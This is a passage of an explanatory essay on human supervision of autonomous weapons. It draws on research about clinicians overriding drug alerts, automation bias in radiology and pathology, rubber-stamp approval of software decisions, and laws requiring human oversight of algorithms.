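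A designer can reverse the default by making the weapon ask for confirmation and break off if none arrives. This puts a human in the loop for that attack and removes much of the problem of slow responders, since the weapon would not attack if the person hesitated or was distracted, or if the radio link failed. Waiting is a reasonable default if the target poses no immediate threat, like a parked vehicle or an empty depot, and the weapon is able to wait and has somewhere harmless to go if it aborts. A circling drone can wait, but an artillery shell cannot. Stopping a car also carries risk, which is why the lane-keeping rule covers hazard lights and the choice of stopping place.

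Armed forces have reasons to resist weapons that abort whenever they lose contact. An enemy can defeat such a weapon by jamming the link, and a target that escapes may go on to kill someone. But missing a target differs in kind from striking the wrong one, because a commander can often attack a missed target later and cannot undo a strike.

A narrower option is to let the weapon proceed in ordinary cases and break off only when something changes, such as a new person entering the area or a drop in the software's confidence in its target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already contains a rule of this type. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. This approach works only if the weapon detects the change. If the software misidentifies a farmer as a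 target with high confidence, the weapon will not break off, so this default helps least with the errors that most need a supervisor.

Waiting is hardest to justify against an incoming missile, because people on the ship may die if the missile is real and the gun holds its fire. Firing is then the more defensible default, provided that the gun attacks only objects that behave like missiles and that civilians are far away. The gun could still hold its fire for anything that might be a crewed aircraft, though air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft that they or their systems mistook for threats. When the gun has to fire by default and the supervisor has only a second or two, the commander protects people mostly by deciding, before switching the gun on, where to put it, what it may shoot at, and for how long.

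## Why do clinicians dismiss warnings, and when are they right to?

A weapon could warn its supervisor when a new person enters the area or when its software's confidence in a target drops. Such warnings help only if the supervisor takes them seriously. Hospital software has been warning doctors, nurses and pharmacists for more than 20 years, and they dismiss most of the warnings, often for good reasons.

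### What dismissing an alert involves

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The ordering software detects that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding and shows an alert naming the drugs and the risk. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, which typically takes a click and a brief reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common reasons are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Other alerts warn about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and doses that are too high, and a pharmacist may see a second alert about the same order.

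The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without following their advice. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent for drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

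The rates vary partly because the alerts differ. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts but only 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts. Rates also vary by setting. Another study found that clinicians overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. An override can also mean different things, because some alerts block the screen until the doctor clicks, while doctors can work around others.

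### Were the overrides mistakes?

Clinicians may override most alerts because most alerts are wrong, or because of alert fatigue, which many people assume is the cause. Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings after exposure to many, most of them unimportant. To distinguish these causes, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review patients' records and judge the overrides against clinical guidelines.

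Some of these reviews found that clinicians were largely right to dismiss warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. About half of all the alerts were for two kinds of anticoagulant prescribed together. The software raised false alarms partly because it checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored patient data such as heart-rhythm readings. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant.

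Other reviews are less reassuring. In one of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers approved 92 percent of allergy overrides but only 12 percent of interaction overrides. In another, the figures were 94 and 84 percent. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the gap between the studies probably reflects differences in the alerts, the clinicians or the standard that reviewers applied. A reviewer who accepts "will monitor" as a good reason will approve far more overrides than one who looks for evidence of the monitoring. Five of the 23 studies checked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

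The type of alert seems to be the best guide to whether clinicians are right to dismiss it. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides over three years. Nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. An allergy alert may be based on an old record that the patient can correct, or may concern a drug the patient has since taken safely. A doctor has less reason to dismiss a warning that a patient's kidneys can't cope with the dose.

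The evidence doesn't establish how much alert fatigue there is, because researchers rarely define it precisely enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition they could use to tell whether fatigue was present. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

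Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should make clinicians dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians wrongly dismiss one kind but respond to others, they may have misjudged that kind, or its design may be poor. In that case, reducing the number of alerts would do little good, and stating the danger more clearly might help more. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

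### Why most alerts are false

Even good software produces mostly false alerts when real problems are rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 orders, of which 1 percent (100) are dangerous. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the dangerous orders. Its specificity is also 90 percent, which means that it correctly stays silent on 90 percent of the 9,900 safe orders and wrongly flags the other 990. The clinicians therefore see 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are true, or 1 in 12. The general formula is

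share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of orders that are dangerous. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 orders when one number changes at a time.

| Dangerous orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 1 in 12 |
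| 1% | 99% | 90% | 99 | 990 | 1 in 11 |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | about 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 9 | 999 | 1 in 112 |

Reducing false alarms makes an alert much more believable, while catching more of the dangerous orders makes little difference. Designers often have to trade one against the other, and a company that fears blame for a missing warning will probably accept more false alarms.

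These invented numbers are close to some real ones. The finding in older patients was 1 in 11, and Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department where 28 of 382 alerts (about 1 in 14) were clinically appropriate.

A clinician who dismisses all 1,080 alerts unread is right 92 percent of the time, so dismissal becomes a habit, but that clinician also misses all 90 real problems. Most people dismiss some alerts but not all. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that people may respond to warnings about as often as the warnings are real. Someone who responded to 1 alert in 12, and couldn't tell at a glance which were real, would catch only about 8 of the 90 problems.

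Whether dismissing alerts is reasonable depends on how long they take to read and how much harm they prevent. Reading all 1,080 at 20 seconds each takes six hours, or four minutes for every real problem. That time is well spent if the problems are serious, but many true alerts concern problems that would never have hurt the patient. Pharmaceutical Press also cites an estimate that clinicians may need to see as many as 300 alerts to avoid one adverse event, which would take 100 minutes at the same reading speed. A doctor with a full waiting room could reasonably decide to spend that time on patients instead.

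### More alerts, less response

Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to seeing it. Between 2010 and mid-2013 the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

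The results mostly support the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, the clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder, so two extra reminders would roughly halve the acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients the clinicians saw made no difference.

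Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats. This is weak evidence of blind habit, because they accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts overall, and a doctor who has already weighed a risk for a patient has little reason to weigh it again at every renewal. The figures for reminders are more informative, because clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats if they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52 percent if they had accepted it.

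Only one of the six reminders introduced during the study lost its effect after an early peak. It concerned flu vaccines, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational. Patients with complicated illnesses set off more alerts and take up more of the doctor's attention, so the number of alerts may not fully explain why doctors dismiss them.

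The timing of an alert can also lead clinicians to dismiss it. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, doctors said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### The 39-pill overdose

In July 2013, the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 39 times the right dose of Septra, a common antibiotic he took regularly. He had a rare genetic disease that caused frequent infections, and the hospital had admitted him for a routine colonoscopy. He should have received one 160-milligram tablet.

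The doctor who ordered the boy's medication did not realise that the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams, as Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who wrote a book about the case, explains in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight and arrived at 38½ tablets. It warned the doctor and then the pharmacist of an overdose, and both clicked past the alert. In a typical month, the hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists 160,000.

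The order went to a $7 million pill-packing robot, which sealed the tablets in bar-coded packages and sent them to the ward. A pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because it was so accurate, according to Rough Type, the blog of the writer Nicholas Carr.

Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for 10 months and was covering an unfamiliar floor, was the last person who could have stopped the error. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she thought the dose looked large, but the head nurse was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode, which confirmed the number, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. He swallowed all the pills. Shortly after midnight he felt numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

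The doctor and the pharmacist saw so many alerts that their habit of clicking past them was understandable. Neither needed expert judgment to see that 38½ tablets was wrong, so they most likely didn't take in what the alert said. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) points out that the software could not distinguish a serious error from a minor one, so a warning about a near-fatal dose appeared among thousands about trivial discrepancies.

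In its own analysis, the hospital found several other causes, including an overly complex ordering screen and a busy, distracting pharmacy. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital also blamed a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and forced stops

The simplest remedy is to remove useless alerts. Wachter wants hospitals to review them one at a time and drop those that everyone clicks past, because "an unnecessary alert is dangerous". The evidence is encouraging but modest. When one children's hospital retired its irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent, according to an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite.

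Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity, so that a fatal drug combination looks different from a minor one. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34 percent at the one that did not. But the first hospital's system also blocked the most severe combinations, so its clinicians could not refuse those alerts. The 100 percent figure is therefore not evidence that ranking alone persuades clinicians.

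A more recent hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, compared three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped just under 1 percent (517 of 52,146). The hospital used different levels for different kinds of error, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the form of the alert.

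The strongest remedy is a hard stop, an alert that clinicians cannot click past. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested one. The alert was meant to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia would receive years later, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. The trial assigned 985 clinicians to the new alert and 986 to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert blocked the order, but clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy or enter that they were using it to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

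Clinicians who received the alert did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

But the alert also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders it blocked. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive measure. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no harm to any of the four. The university's ethics board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group, but it ended the trial early.

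It is unclear whether the board was right to stop. The alert prevented dozens of risky orders, but the researchers had not worked out how many patients would have bled without it. Strom and Schinnar say they cannot tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

That gap is common in research on alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that 58 of them reported better prescribing, though most fell short on quality. Drug interaction alerts did worse than most other kinds, improving prescribing in only five of ten studies. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the drop in the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent was small enough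 that it could have been due to chance. Getting clinicians to follow more alerts therefore does little good unless the alerts correctly identify which patients are in danger.

### If a weapon warned its supervisor

Suppose a weapon's software displays "possible civilian" whenever it has doubts about a target. If 1 target in 100 is a civilian and the software is as accurate as in the hospital example, 11 of every 12 warnings will be false, and the supervisor will probably learn to dismiss them. If 1 in 10 is a civilian, half the warnings will be true. Warnings from the same software would therefore be least reliable where civilians are rare, and a supervisor there could be in the habit of dismissing them by the time a family appears. An army would need to measure the share of warnings that are false in the places where it plans to use the weapon. It would also need to check a sample of dismissed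 warnings, because the override rate alone doesn't show whether supervisors are careless or sensible.

Supervisors may have less excuse than doctors for dismissing a warning. Doctors are often right to override because they have information the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. A supervisor watching the same video feed that the software analyzes may have no such information. But few weapons will produce anything like 160,000 warnings a month, so supervisors may be less likely to dismiss them out of habit. We can't tell from the hospital studies how these differences balance out.

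An army could instead make the weapon halt at every warning. The Pennsylvania trial suggests that this would prevent more wrong attacks than a message on a screen, but that some halts would be mistakes. A mistaken halt could get people killed if the weapon is defending a ship. Clinicians with an urgent case could phone the pharmacy, but a supervisor with seven seconds to decide has no time to call anyone. Forced halts therefore make the most sense for a few serious warnings in attacks that can wait. Ranking the warnings would be harder than in a hospital, because software can calculate that a dose is 39 times too high but may be unable to estimate how likely it is that a man with a shovel is a farmer.

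A doctor who overrides an alert rejects the machine's advice, while an officer who approves a target proposed by software follows it. Override rates of 80 percent therefore suggest, if anything, that people readily disregard computers, not that officers will approve wrong targets the way clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice from AI. But dismissing a warning and accepting a recommendation both let people get on with the job, and people can do either without checking. In San Francisco, the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning, and then the nurse trusted a wrong barcode over her own doubts. If a weapon's software usually proposes good targets and usually gives false warnings, its supervisor has reason to accept the targets and dismiss the warnings, both of which let the attack go ahead.

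## When does approval become a rubber stamp?

Approval is a rubber stamp when a person gives it without an independent check that could have led to refusal. An officer can formally approve an attack by accepting a target proposed by software with one click and no thought. The record of the approval looks the same whether or not the officer made such a check, so an army needs some other way to tell.

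### A test for a real check

An approver is really checking a machine's recommendations only if all of these are true:

- They have enough time to examine the case.
- They have evidence that does not come from the machine.
- They can refuse without penalty.
- They sometimes do refuse.

A designer can easily provide evidence that only looks independent. A confidence score, or a box drawn around a figure on the screen, comes from the same software as the recommendation, so it can't expose a mistake in that recommendation. A patrol's radio report can, because it doesn't come from the software. Raw video is partly independent, because the officer may interpret it differently from the software, but a blurred image can mislead them both.

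People may follow software they don't trust because rejecting its advice could harm their careers. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophy paper from Delft University of Technology, cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably, but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licence.

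Refusals are the easiest condition to count, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose an officer refuses 10 of 1,000 proposed targets. If the software made 10 mistakes and those were the ones refused, the officer caught every mistake. If it made 100 mistakes, the officer missed at least 90. The officer might also have refused 10 good targets and approved every bad one. We can't judge an officer by a low refusal rate without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong. Never refusing is stronger evidence of a rubber stamp, but only if the software is known to make mistakes.

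### A second per claim

Sometimes reviewers spend so little time on each decision that the time alone shows their approval is a rubber stamp. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, a large American health insurer. Its software flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors could deny the flagged claims in batches. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not look at patients' records.

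Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the review happened after treatment. That is a fair point about the harm, although a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. But it does not explain what the doctors contributed. Cigna did not need doctors to apply the matching rule if it was sound, and 1.2 seconds was too short for a doctor to discover that it was wrong about a patient.

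### Doctors who followed wrong advice

People also make commission errors when they have time to look at the case. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 study of pilots who faced an engine fire in a simulator. When an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine, 75 percent of pilots did so, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggested category was always correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong. The table shows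 how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Readers | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that even very experienced mammogram readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were wrong more often than right when the AI's advice was wrong.

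The experiment compared correct advice with incorrect advice but made no comparison with unaided reading, so some of the errors may have come from mammograms that were hard to read anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to practice. A real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would probably not stay in use for long, although a more accurate one would give mammogram readers more reason to trust it.

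Experience protected readers better in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

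An AI tool can mislead mammogram readers more when it misses a cancer than when it flags healthy tissue. In a study published in July 2026, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the tool marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they often dismissed the mark, and they judged those cases better than they had without AI. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked for Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

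Eye-tracking cameras recorded only small changes in how these readers looked at the cancers the tool had missed. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. They seem to have looked at the images almost as much as before but concluded more readily that nothing was wrong, much like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the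 others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

A doctor can make the same mistake as a machine without deferring to it, because a hard case can mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 percent if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and on these figures more than two thirds of the agreement would have happened anyway.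 The AI also helped doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 75 percent of consultations with it and 62 percent without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Failing to look and declining to believe

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without checking evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Suppose software labels a man as a fighter, but video shows him carrying a shovel. An officer who approves the strike without watching the video shows weak bias. An officer who sees the shovel and approves the strike because the software is usually right shows strong bias.

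Neither label fits someone who had no real chance to check. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore classify the few-second approvals reported from Israeli analysts using the Lavender targeting system as misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) comes closest to measuring strong bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment in 67 of 560 estimates. The switch improved the answer in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, or 7 percent of all estimates. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

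Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak bias a kind of negligence, because the person should have looked. They think strong bias is worse for two reasons. It can undermine a person's autonomy, since someone who concludes that a lump is probably malignant and then discharges the patient is acting against their own belief. It also defeats the purpose of having a person there, because when lives are at stake, approvers must justify their decision by the facts of the case, not by the system's usual reliability. They even consider an error caused by strong bias more troubling than the same error by a machine that people had openly authorised to decide alone.

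Jovchevski and colleagues argue that your trust in a machine should match what it can actually do, however unsure you feel. They are answering the objection that it is rational for an unsure person to follow a machine that is right more often than they are. They imagine a loan officer who knows that the software has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, but who accepts its rejection of one because its general record is good. The officer ignored a specific reason to discount the software's decision in that case.

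This reply seems right when the approver knows about such a weakness. An approver who doesn't is harder to fault for following a machine with a better record, even if the decision turns out badly. The pathologists would have done slightly better by keeping their own answers in the 67 disputed cases, but a difference of 38 to 29 is too small to show that switching was foolish.

The two forms of rubber-stamping need different remedies, whichever is morally worse. More time or a second camera may help an officer who hasn't looked, but will do little for one who has looked and deferred to the machine.

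### Why a better machine may not help much

The damage from passive approval depends on three numbers:

wrong approvals = cases × machine's error rate × share of errors the person misses

In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. An alert officer misses 20 percent of the errors, so 20 wrong targets get through. The army then buys software that is wrong only 2 percent of the time. The officers come to trust it and miss 80 percent of the errors, so 16 wrong targets in 1,000 get through.

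| Machine's errors | Share missed | Errors caught | Wrong approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 | 4 |
| 2% | 80% | 4 | 16 |
| 2% | 100% | 0 | 20 |

The new software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but wrong approvals fall only from 20 to 16. If the officers had stayed alert, they would have fallen to 4. If the new software also proposes targets faster, wrong approvals could rise above the original 20, because 5,000 targets at the same rates would lead to 80.

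A miss rate of 80 percent is plausible. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists chose the wrong category for about 80 percent of the mammograms on which the system gave wrong advice, even though it was wrong often enough for them to notice. The formula leaves out the harm of refusing good recommendations, so it should not be the only measure of an approver.

### People also ignore good advice

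An approver can be too suspicious of a machine as well as too deferential to it. People sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgment.

People can also neglect good advice without distrusting the machine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could also search the web. They judged 73.5 percent correctly, about the same as the AI alone.

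That average combines two opposite results. When the AI was unsure, people did better than it did. For example, when its estimate was exactly 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's estimate appropriate weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29 percent were true.

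The same people also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50 percent. So a person can check less because of a machine and still fail to use the information it provides. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found something similar among doctors. Those with access to a language model did no better than those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

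The fact-checkers were members of the public playing for small bonuses, and officers may behave differently. But the result is evidence against a simple rule that people defer to machines. They seem to defer more when the task is hard for them and less when they feel sure of their answer, whether or not they are right.

Agarwal and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. A weapon that worked this way would choose its own targets whenever it was confident, which is what the supervisor is supposed to prevent. People would also have no chance to correct the mistakes it made when confident.

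### Rules that make bad systems acceptable

Governments often respond to worries about software by requiring a person to approve its decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that do this for public services such as courts and welfare offices. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for some important decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

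Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight have two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules require. As a result, the rules can do harm by letting an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency and the vendor can then blame a junior employee, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

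Green would require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the system without approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. His claim about the research is fair if "reliably" means often enough to make a bad system safe. Human checks can still catch errors, since Dratsch's very experienced readers got 45 percent of the wrongly labelled mammograms right.

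The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Awareness did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from this bias, and the Act does not require anyone to show that the bias is absent. The duty also falls on the supplier, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload.

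### Making approval harder to give blindly

One remedy is to have approvers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This forces them to look at the case, and gives an auditor a list of every time they changed their mind. They may still abandon a correct answer, as the pathologists' reversals show. Recording a judgment first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

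Another safeguard is to require reasons, either from the machine or from the person. Spitzer's team tested machine reasons in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Some saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, some saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some saw step-by-step reasoning. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list accepted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for each of the other two groups. The clearest result is that the list did harm, although step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy by 12 points compared with no AI. Other studies reviewed by Jovchevski and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

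Asking for reasons works better if it applies to approvals as well as refusals, because approving is easier when only refusals require a written justification. An approver could have to name one fact, other than the machine's recommendation, that supports the decision. People will probably learn to enter a stock phrase, as doctors do when they override an alert with "will monitor", so somebody has to read the answers. It also matters what people are held accountable for. In an experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task.

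The most direct way to measure the share of errors a person misses is to mix in seeded errors, which are recommendations the organisation knows to be wrong, with the real ones. The refusal rate doesn't show this share. The test needs a fair number of seeded errors, because an officer who misses 1 in 10 would still catch 30 in a row about 4 percent of the time. The seeded errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, and they must never be able to trigger a real strike.

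Audits can find the mistakes that seeding leaves out. A second person reviews a random sample of approvals without seeing the machine's recommendation, and the organisation compares the results. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove because many decisions have no agreed correct answer. An audit can still measure how often a careful reviewer disagrees, and it can flag approvals that took only a second. Seeding and audits look like the strongest of these remedies because they measure how well people are checking. But an audit catches a wrong approval too late to prevent the harm it caused.

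### The officer at the screen

The medical studies are good evidence that an officer approving targets chosen by software will sometimes accept a wrong one that they would have rejected without the software. The studies don't show how often this would happen, because the researchers chose how many recommendations would be wrong or used unusually hard cases, and none of the participants could harm a patient. An officer who knows that people will die may take more care, and may have a lawyer and an intelligence analyst in the room. The lawyer and analyst would be useful checks only if they had evidence beyond what is on the officer's screen.

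Some conditions are worse for the officer than for the radiologist. A radiologist sees the whole mammogram, whereas an officer may get a summary that the software has already filtered. Radiologists can also learn from biopsies and later scans that the AI was wrong. After a strike, the officer may never find out that the person killed was a civilian, and so may keep trusting the software. A junior officer who refuses a target may also have to explain the refusal to a commander who wants the target struck.

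An army could apply the four-part test before it deploys such software. It could set a minimum time for each approval, supply at least one source of information that the software does not use, and protect officers who refuse. It could then plant errors and count how many get through. If officers miss most of them, the approval step does not justify using software that would be unacceptable without it.

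## What has happened when soldiers supervised targeting systems?

Soldiers have supervised automatic weapons since the 1980s, but armed forces seldom publish figures on how many of the weapons' mistakes soldiers catch. The direct evidence comes mostly from cases that went badly enough to cause an inquiry or a leak. Official investigators documented two air-defence cases in detail. The recent cases, from Gaza and the 2026 war with Iran, involve decision-support systems, and journalists have reported them largely from anonymous sources.

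### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

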